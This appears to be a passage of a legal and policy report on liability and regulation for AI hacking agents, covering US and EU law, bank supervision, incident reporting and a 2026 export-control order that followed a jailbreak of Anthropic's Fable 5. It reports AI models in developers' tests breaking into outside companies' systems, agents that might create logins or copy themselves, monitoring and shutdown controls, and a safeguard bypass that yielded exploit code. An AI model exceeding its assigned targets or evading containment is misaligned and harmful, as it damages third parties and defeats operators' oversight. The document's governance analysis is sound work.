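An August ruling makes developers less likely to be liable under the CFAA for what their customers do. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals court found Amazon unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court based this on the agent's traffic going through the user's own machine. It left open how the CFAA applies to a more autonomous agent or one that contacts a website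 directly, and it did not rule on negligence or contract claims.

In its own tests, a developer sets the task and runs the agent on its own systems. The ruling gives the developer little protection then, because there is no outside user to blame.

Britain may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says it is uncertain whether Britain's 1990 computer-misuse law should make it an offence to release a harmful system negligently or recklessly. Regulators could still get involved if personal data is stolen. The Record notes that a breach like the one involving Opus 4.7 creates risks under British and European data-protection law for both Anthropic and the company its model hacked.

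### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to fill the gap in the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US bill under which a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

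Every leading developer already tests its models' hacking skills and often publishes the results, so it could rarely deny knowing what its models could do. Most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That is close to the test for breach in negligence, but with criminal penalties. A developer would have trouble predicting which safeguards a jury would accept.

In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Both bills face political obstacles. Hawley's call for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

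### What Europe's new product rules cover

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused the damage. The directive treats software, including software used online, as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claim over a model already on sale, such as Mythos 5.2, may still fall under the 1985 rules.

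Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, or property used only for business.

Neither Hugging Face nor a bank could therefore claim under it. If hackers shut down a hospital's systems and a patient was injured as a result, the patient could claim but the hospital could not. A family could claim if hackers destroyed its photographs, but not if the photographs were only leaked.

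The directive also lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. This could help the patient with causation, although the developer can try to rebut the presumption. The patient would still have to argue that a model is defective because a criminal's prompts led it to carry out an attack, and the directive does not settle whether that counts as a defect.

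The patient may find it simpler to sue the maker of the software whose flaw let the attacker in. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, and a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. The new rules may therefore put more pressure on companies that patch slowly than on developers whose models find the flaws.

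Open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it "outside the course of a commercial activity". A volunteer who publishes a modified model would probably qualify. Moonshot is a company, so its position is less clear. A business that builds Kimi into a product it sells in Europe counts as its manufacturer and would be liable for it.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the developer and its customer sets how they share a loss, but it cannot bind a third party that is hacked. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms limited each side's liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses. Anthropic promised to defend customers against claims that the service infringed intellectual property, and customers promised to defend Anthropic against claims arising from use that broke its rules.

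Under terms like these, a testing firm that pays the developer $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000 from it, even if the firm owed a hacked supplier $2 million. Customers who lose access may get nothing. When Anthropic's models went offline in June because of the US export directive, businesses in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

Common open-source licences supply the software "as is", with no warranty. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, no contract can remove a manufacturer's liability to an injured person.

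Insurance may not cover the rest. Many US insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which since January 2026 has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The 2025 espionage campaign was probably not that severe, but an attack on a national power grid could be.

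### Should developers be liable for more?

The argument for wider liability starts from the developer's control over a closed model. The developer can monitor its use, close accounts and pay for better tests, while the victim can do none of this. Hawley argues that companies would take more care over safety if they were liable for the damage. The incidents of 2026 support his argument, since some of the precautions Anthropic lists were ordinary checks that it and Irregular could have made beforehand.

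In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compares a developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked and is responsible even without intending any harm. The traditional rule in American law is stricter, because the owner of a wild animal is usually liable for injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. Under a similar rule for hacking tests, victims would not have to argue over which precautions were reasonable.

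One objection to holding developers liable for misuse is that liability would fall mainly on those that already restrict access. Anthropic and OpenAI have American offices, money and detailed records. Moonshot is in Beijing, and an American victim who won a judgment against it might have trouble collecting. Somebody who strips the safeguards from an open model and republishes it anonymously may be impossible to find. Liability could then make the most closely supervised models more expensive, while attackers moved to the least supervised ones.

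Wider liability could also make safeguards worse for defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading closed models, the models' filters blocked the work, and the company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines (The Record). If developers are liable for every attack their filters miss but face no penalty for blocking defenders, they have a reason to make the filters stricter.

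These objections are strong when strangers misuse a model, and they get stronger as open models catch up, but they are weak when the harm comes from a developer's own tests. Although attackers can download Kimi, a company is still responsible for containing an experiment it chose to run, and stricter containment of such experiments does not block customers' work.

Liability for tests could discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and told victims about break-ins they had not noticed. A company facing large claims might search less thoroughly or keep fewer records. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by lowering penalties for developers that report promptly and raising them for those that hide an incident, while preserving the victim's right to compensation.

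## What is an enterprise accountable for?

An enterprise that runs an AI hacking agent is accountable for which systems the agent accesses and for what happens to the flaws it finds. Few binding rules mention such agents, but existing rules on cybersecurity, incidents and suppliers still apply to them. These rules rarely require a company to report a flaw that no attacker has exploited. But once a company knows about a serious flaw, it will find it much harder to justify not fixing it.

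An enterprise that runs such a tool may also supply software, as a bank does when it gives customers a mobile app.

### Keeping an agent on its target

Suppose a bank wants an agent to attack its payment system and report the weak points. The bank first has to list the systems the agent may access, and it can give permission only for its own. If the payment system runs on rented cloud servers and exchanges messages with a supplier, the bank must either get permission from the cloud provider and the supplier or leave their systems off the list.

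In October, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives advice on containing agents. (US agencies have called AI "super intelligence" since an executive order this autumn.) The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

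The agencies recommend telling the agent the limits of its task and separately restricting its network access, if possible to a short list of approved addresses behind a monitored gateway. The bank needs both, because clear instructions make the agent less likely to stray, but only the network controls can stop it if it does. Before this year's break-ins, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all believed that their test systems were cut off from the internet, so the bank should also check that the barrier works. The agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

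The agent should also have no more access than the task requires. For the payment test, the bank could create an account that expires when the run ends, can't move real money and can read only invented customer records. A separate account also lets investigators tell the agent's actions from the staff's in the logs. The bank should keep those logs somewhere the agent can't alter them.

Closing the program may not stop an agent that has created a new login or started a copy of itself elsewhere, so the bank must also be able to revoke credentials and cut network connections. The agencies recommend rehearsing the shutdown. In November, several large and midsize US banks were limiting their agents' access and running time and reviewing emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to International Business Times' *US Banks Tighten Controls On AI Agents. Emergency 'Kill Switches' Under Review* (2026),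 which cites Reuters.

The bank also has to decide which events its staff must escalate. The agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An agent that leaves the payment system and enters a supplier's network has caused a control incident. If the gateway blocks the attempt, the bank should probably record a near-miss and find out why it happened. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in a file. For the bank, those are ordinary cyberattacks, though they may be just as damaging.

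Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October that companies should treat AI models as insider risks, The Next Web reported. On this view, a model is like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or be working for someone else, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The comparison is useful because companies already know how to limit what one employee can do alone. It works less well for deterrence, because an agent has no job or liberty to lose. An agent can also do in minutes what would take a dishonest employee weeks, so controls that rely on somebody noticing odd behaviour at a monthly review are too slow.

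### Does a person have to approve each step?

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, distinguishes two kinds of human control. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a human "on the loop" watches and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

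Having an employee approve every step an agent takes soon becomes impractical. If the agent performs 2,000 actions overnight and each takes 30 seconds to judge, the review will last almost 17 hours. An employee under that pressure will probably start approving actions by habit, and the enterprise will then have little control over the agent even though it has a record of each approval.

Some supervisors have drawn the same conclusion. Executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026). Under the FSB's non-binding 2023 toolkit on outside suppliers, a financial institution likewise remains responsible for managing the risks of services it buys.

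This kind of accountability needs a named person. British banks must make senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can fine those who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank properly managed the supplier carrying out a computer migration, which failed. An executive who buys an AI agent and never asks how it will be contained would be in a similar position, even if a junior employee had clicked "approve".

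Approval is still worth requiring for actions that are hard to undo. A bank could let the agent search freely, require a person's consent before it runs an exploit against a live system, and have someone on duty who can stop the agent. People also need to check the findings before engineers change any code, since a plausible but mistaken report can lead engineers to change a working system.

### What bank supervisors expect

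On 17 April 2026, ten days after the launch of Mythos Preview, the US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on a faulty model, for example to predict who will repay a loan. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators promised to ask banks for information about their use of both.

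Leaving some tools out of the guidance created a smaller gap than it might appear, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers. The regulators also say they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for the excluded tools.

The binding rules apply whatever tool a bank uses. Federal information-security standards require it to protect customer data and oversee its service providers. It must also report serious incidents to its regulator, and it must follow the same lending and payment rules when an agent does the work. Bankers fairly complain that nobody had told them how to apply these rules to an agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says the April guidance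 left bankers to resolve many of their concerns about agentic AI themselves.

On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a modest open-weight model with the password to a live payment system would need tighter control than Mythos 5.2 reading a copy of the source code.

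The framework covers most of the controls described above. It suggests that a bank record what an agent is for, which data and systems it may use, who is accountable for it, and when to suspend it. These steps are optional (a bank "may" take them), and Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new requirements. A bank therefore cannot breach the framework itself, but examiners can use it to choose their questions, and a bank that cannot answer them may turn out to have broken one of the binding rules.

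About 79% of US banks also answer to a state regulator, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining banks' AI (Pape, 2026). The federal system has fewer banks, 961, but they hold 67% of the assets of all US banks (OCC, 2026).

European authorities have put more emphasis on AI-driven attacks. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). In July, it published a formal warning that AI models can now write a working exploit in minutes or hours, a task that used to take experts days or weeks (*Warning on systemic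 cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models*, 2026). The ESRB expects the models to help defenders too, but only gradually over the next few years.

The ESRB can issue warnings but cannot give banks orders. It wants supervisors to make sure boards are committed to reducing the risk and banks have clear lines of accountability. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks, went further and asked them for an action plan with concrete measures by 31 October. At the end of July, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities issued a joint statement calling for a consistent, risk-based approach, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026).

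The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found in July that rapid advances in AI, and unequal access to it, had increased cyber risks. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) reports that the Bank told firms to act on a joint statement it had issued in May with the FCA and the Treasury. In it, the three said that current models outperform a skilled practitioner at much lower cost. UK Finance (2026) says the Bank and the PRA will consult on how firms manage cyber risk, which may lead to rules.

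Unequal access puts smaller banks in a difficult position. A bank that could not get Mythos Preview in the spring was still responsible for defending its customers against attackers who might later have an equally capable tool.

### When must a company report?

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, including flaws in products already sold. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the timetable, and ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that one online form reaches both ENISA and the national authorities concerned.

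Other rules apply to organisations that use software. The EU's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, health and transport, generally for organisations with at least 50 staff, and takes effect through each country's law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, and for them its reporting rules replace those in NIS2. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents since 2023, and bank regulators have had a separate rule since 2022.

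| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Learning that attackers are using a flaw in the product, or that a severe incident has affected its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice. Final report 14 days after a fix is available or, for an incident, a month after the fuller notice |
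| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in listed sectors | Learning of a significant incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours. Final report a month after the second notice |
| DORA (EU) | Financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and at most 24 hours after learning of it. Second report within 72 hours of the first, final report a month later |
| SEC rule (US) | Listed companies | Deciding that an incident is material | 4 business days |
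| Bank incident rule (US) | Banks | Determining that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| New York financial rules | Firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | Determining that a reportable incident has occurred | 72 hours |

The thresholds for reporting an incident vary. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. DORA uses several numerical tests, including whether an incident affects more than 10% of a service's clients or costs more than €100,000. The SEC sets no figure; its test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. Another US law, passed in 2022, provides for critical-infrastructure companies to report incidents within 72 hours, but this duty depends on an implementing rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA.

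None of these deadlines starts just because an AI tool has found a flaw. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report on a flaw only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*). According to TechTarget, the duty doesn't cover routine bugs or flaws patched before anyone exploits them. A software maker could therefore know of hundreds of serious flaws without having to report any of them. If attackers start exploiting one, the maker must report it within 24 hours of learning this, even if it has no patch.

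On a literal reading of the Act, according to ComplexDiscovery, fines apply only from 11 December 2027. They can then reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, though small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects used in commercial products, don't have to report until December 2027 either, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Many software makers will need the time, since 66% of software producers in a survey cited in Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) were unfamiliar with the Act.

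Duties to repair flaws are less precise than duties to report them. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to fix flaws without delay and bar them from launching products with known exploitable flaws. NIS2 already requires organisations to handle vulnerabilities as part of managing their risks, and New York's rules require financial firms to repair flaws promptly, starting with the riskiest. None of the three sets a deadline in days. The United States has no general equivalent of the European duty on software makers to report exploited flaws.

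Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that the reporting duties will increase the pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell customers about them. That seems right, because when a company has to report an attack, the regulator will probably ask how long it had known about the exploited flaw.

### What changes once a company knows

Regulators can hold a company's knowledge of a flaw against it, as they did with the credit bureau Equifax. In March 2017 Equifax received an alert about a critical flaw in software it used. Its security team told staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody made sure they had. Attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, treated the failure to follow up as evidence of unreasonable security, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle the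 case.

The Equifax flaw was public and a patch existed. A company that scans its software with an AI tool can be in a similar position, because it may learn of flaws that nobody else has heard of. Without a scan, a company sued after a break-in can argue that it could not reasonably have known about the flaw. After a scan, its files may contain dated records that describe the flaw, rate its severity and perhaps include a working exploit. A claimant in a US lawsuit can usually demand these records. Having a law firm commission the scan gives only partial protection, because courts have sometimes ordered companies to hand over security reports commissioned by their lawyers.

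What a company knows also affects what it can safely say. A bank may mislead investors by telling them a breach "could" happen if its staff know the risk is greater than that suggests. It may also mislead customers by telling them its software meets high standards if staff know it doesn't. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds partly on this basis. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed a claim about the company's published security statement to continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court made a final decision on that claim.

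Banks have less control than most companies over who sees the list. US examiners can see highly sensitive information throughout an examination, which could include details of open flaws. That makes the regulators a target too. In July, the agencies committed to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material breach of its confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevents them (Federal Reserve, 2026).

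A company would be unwise to avoid scanning for these reasons, because a court could still find it at fault. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm that its crews would have known about with a suitable radio. Most tugs had no such radio, but the court still found the company at fault because radios were cheap and useful. A court could reason the same way about a company that never ran a widely available scanner, particularly now that attackers can run one on its products.

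For a company with more security flaws than it can fix, the best protection against liability is a record of sensible choices. The company should be able to show when it confirmed each flaw, why it repaired some before others, and what it did in the meantime, such as disconnecting a vulnerable server. Courts and regulators generally require reasonable care, so a company that repaired its most dangerous flaws first has a good defense even if an attacker exploited a less dangerous one that it had not yet fixed.

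### An illustrative backlog

In this invented example, a firm's AI tool returns 400 findings. Checking confirms that 240 (60%) are real flaws, of which 24 (10%) are critical. The firm can repair 25 flaws a week. The table compares three ways of working through the findings, assuming that engineers who skip the checking spend as much time on a false alarm as on a real flaw.

| | No checking or sorting | Checked but not sorted | Checked, critical flaws first |
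|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the queue | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| Time to clear it | 16 weeks (112 days) | 9.6 weeks (67 days) | 9.6 weeks (67 days) |
| Critical flaws still open after 4 weeks | About 18 | About 14 | 0 |
| When the last critical flaw is fixed | Probably week 16 | Probably week 10 | Week 1 |

Checking saves the firm more than six weeks of work. Sorting doesn't shorten the queue, but it lets the firm close every critical flaw in the first week. If the firm worked in random order, it would probably still have 21 or 22 of them open by then.

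At an hour per finding, one person would need ten weeks to check all 400. The firm would do better to start with the findings that the model rates as critical, even though these ratings tend to be too high, and pass each one to engineers as soon as it is confirmed.

If Anthropic had reported these flaws under its 2027 disclosure limits, the firm would have 30 days to repair those of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. It can repair about 107 flaws in 30 days, enough for the 24 critical flaws and 83 of high severity. It would repair about 160 in 45 days and miss the limit on the remaining 80. A firm that runs the scan itself has no such outside deadline and can set its own timetable.

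The firm cannot meet the 24-hour reporting deadline by repairing flaws faster. It fixes about five flaws in a working day, so number 150 in the queue would normally wait about 30 working days. If attackers start using that flaw, the firm must send a warning within 24 hours, move the flaw to the front of the queue and delay another repair.

Whether the firm finishes before attackers have a comparable tool depends on when it starts. It needs 67 days. If it had started when Mythos 5 was released, it would have had 149 days before the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, leaving 82 for users to install the patches. Starting on 21 August, when Claude Security began using Mythos 5, it would have had 76 days and finished with nine to spare. Starting on 6 October, it would have had only 30 days. It could have fixed all its critical flaws in that time, but about 133 others would still have been open.

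The example also understates the firm's problem, because it assumes only one scan. If every month brought another 400 findings, 240 of them real, the firm could repair about 109 and its backlog would grow by about 131 a month. At a repair rate of 25 a week, it can keep up with at most about 41 new findings a week. Above that, a better scanner mainly adds to the list of flaws the firm knows about but has not repaired, and the firm faces all the legal consequences of knowing about them.

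The firm could speed up by testing its patches less. The ESRB warns that banks may have to choose between staying exposed and risking outages from untested patches. If less testing doubled the rate to 50 repairs a week, but one patch in 50 broke something, the firm would clear its queue in under five weeks and suffer about five outages. That might be acceptable for an internal website, but a payment system that fails five times in five weeks could do more harm than the flaws, and the bank might have to report each failure as an incident.

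Some remedies require no new code. In June the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies advised organisations not only to patch faster but also to limit unnecessary access and outside connections and to deal with old, unsupported systems (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A firm that retires an old server no longer has to patch any of that server's flaws.

### Judging a model that someone else built

An enterprise decides what its agent can reach, so it can be held accountable for that access even though it did not train the model and cannot inspect it. Enterprises object that they cannot be accountable for such a model, and they are right that a bank has no practical way to tell from the outside why Mythos 5.2 behaves as it does. However, most of the controls described above work without anyone understanding the model.

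A bank can also measure how well an agent performs on the bank's own systems. It could plant 20 known flaws in a copy of its payment software and let the agent search. If the agent reports 25 flaws, 15 of them planted and ten false alarms, it has missed a quarter of the planted flaws and two in five of its reports are wrong. This gives the bank a rough idea of how much checking to budget for, but it does not show how the agent would behave in an unusual situation.

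The bank has to ask the developer about anything it can't test itself. It should request results showing how often the exact version it will use attacks systems outside its assigned targets. These results can differ greatly between models sold for the same work, as they did for GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. The bank also needs notice before the developer replaces the model, because the new version may behave differently.

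Prompt notice of incidents matters as much, because a customer cannot count on detecting them itself. Some of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. The contract should specify how soon the developer must report an incident involving the model and which logs it will share. If the developer does not retain the customer's data, the customer has to keep its own logs, or there may be nothing to examine.

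The bank should also ask for notice before the developer withdraws a service. A government order can cut off access too suddenly for notice, as happened in June, so the bank needs a second tool or a way to do the work by hand. This fallback must be ready in advance if the bank relies on the agent to sort security alerts every night, but a few weeks without the agent will do little harm if the bank uses it only for a quarterly scan.

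European banks have some legal support in these negotiations. DORA requires their contracts with technology suppliers to include help during incidents and minimum notice periods for ending the service. For critical functions, the contract must also give the bank the right to inspect the supplier and time to move to another. If a developer refuses these terms, it is hard for a bank to use its model for a critical function. US regulators are revising their guidance on outside suppliers, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that in November they extended the comment period by a month.

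Large banks can insist on such terms, but a credit union with one security employee will usually have to accept the developer's standard contract. It also cannot have someone watch an agent overnight. The OCC says that 695 of the 961 banks in the federal system have less than $1 billion in assets. The ESRB observes that many of the costs of defence are fixed, so they are a greater burden on small institutions, and that a weak institution can endanger others connected to it.

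A small bank can reduce what it has to supervise by having a product such as Claude Security scan its code instead of steering an agent itself, installing updates automatically, and paying a specialist to do the riskier tests. It still needs somebody to read the results and decide what to fix. Many small banks run on software from a few large suppliers, and they can only report flaws in that software and wait for the supplier to repair them. Federal regulators have legal authority to examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks, which small banks could not do alone. The bank remains responsible to its customers for choosing the supplier and for acting on any warning it receives.

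## What can governments and regulators require of developers?

Governments can require developers to provide test results or notice of a withdrawal, whereas a bank can only ask for them. The United States can cut off foreign access to an American closed model within hours, as it did in June 2026, but its routine testing is voluntary. The European Union has the widest formal powers but has only begun to use them. Britain tests models by agreement with developers. None of the three can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

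### The order of 12 June

The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its public release. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

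Senior officials then held several tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls as a "last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

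On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners working in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly.

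Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. The models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute. Wilful violations of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so it would have been risky for the company to keep serving customers while it disputed the order.

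The restrictions were first eased on 26 June, when a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic changed its safeguards and made promises about its conduct. A new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on future releases and report malicious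 activity.

Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, and Poireault reports that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Glasswing's other members, at home and abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who got Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' hacking skills provide some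 factual basis for using the second power. But the law firm knows of no precedent for applying it to all foreigners, regardless of country.

The larger difficulty for export controls is that customers of a closed model receive only its answers, never its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the bill suggests House members thought the government lacked this power.

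The government could reply that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign developer can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though the recipient can sometimes work back to its source code. Another theory is that a dangerous answer is itself controlled technology, for example if it contains what someone needs to build an attack tool. That would support a ban on such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

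The government's legal case is strongest for controlling the model weights. But such a control would apply to Anthropic's foreign researchers without affecting ordinary users, and some of those researchers might be needed to repair the safeguards.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. A legal challenge takes far longer than a shutdown, so the legal doubts made little difference to a company deciding what to do on a Friday evening.

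### Did the danger justify it?

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

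Anthropic stood to gain from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Nearly 80 security executives and experts similarly warned in an open letter that the order took good tools from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

The government could have made a better argument. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards prevented the public from using its full hacking ability. A bypass found within three days might have been the first of several, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass. This is a good reason for urgent testing, but it applies equally to other companies' models with comparable abilities, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on those.

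Some observers suspected that a grudge lay behind the order to Anthropic, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. OpenAI's experience counts against that at least partly. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were. It also said this should not become the long-term default. The two cases are not fully comparable, because OpenAI received a request before its release and Anthropic received an order afterwards.

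Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute. It has also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. A published scale would let a government say in advance which score justifies a shutdown, although the government would be relying on companies that sell the models to define what counts as severe.

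### Allied access

The order made no exception for allies. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a model which British researchers were studying and hospitals were testing had been "switched off by a foreign government". Researchers at AISI, who had helped test the disputed safeguards about a week earlier, presumably lost access too.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The known facts support him, since the complaint concerned Fable 5's safeguards and American customers also lost the model. Whatever the motive, a European hospital would still have lost access.

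Woodward and Rogoyski conclude more generally that Washington can now withdraw a closed American model by administrative order, without notice or published criteria. They compare this with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded by building Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and China built BeiDou.

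Few countries could copy that response with AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and say that the United States and China control about 90% of the relevant computing power. Open-weight models are a cheaper safeguard. If a British hospital runs Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own machines, no order from Washington can switch it off. But China could stop its companies from publishing later versions, and the hospital's copy would gradually become outdated.

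They do not think the danger is acute yet, because most successful break-ins still depend on basic failings such as unpatched systems. An organisation that lost access to Mythos 5 in June lost time it could have spent finding flaws, but it could still install patches and change default passwords. The risk grows as daily defence depends more on the models.

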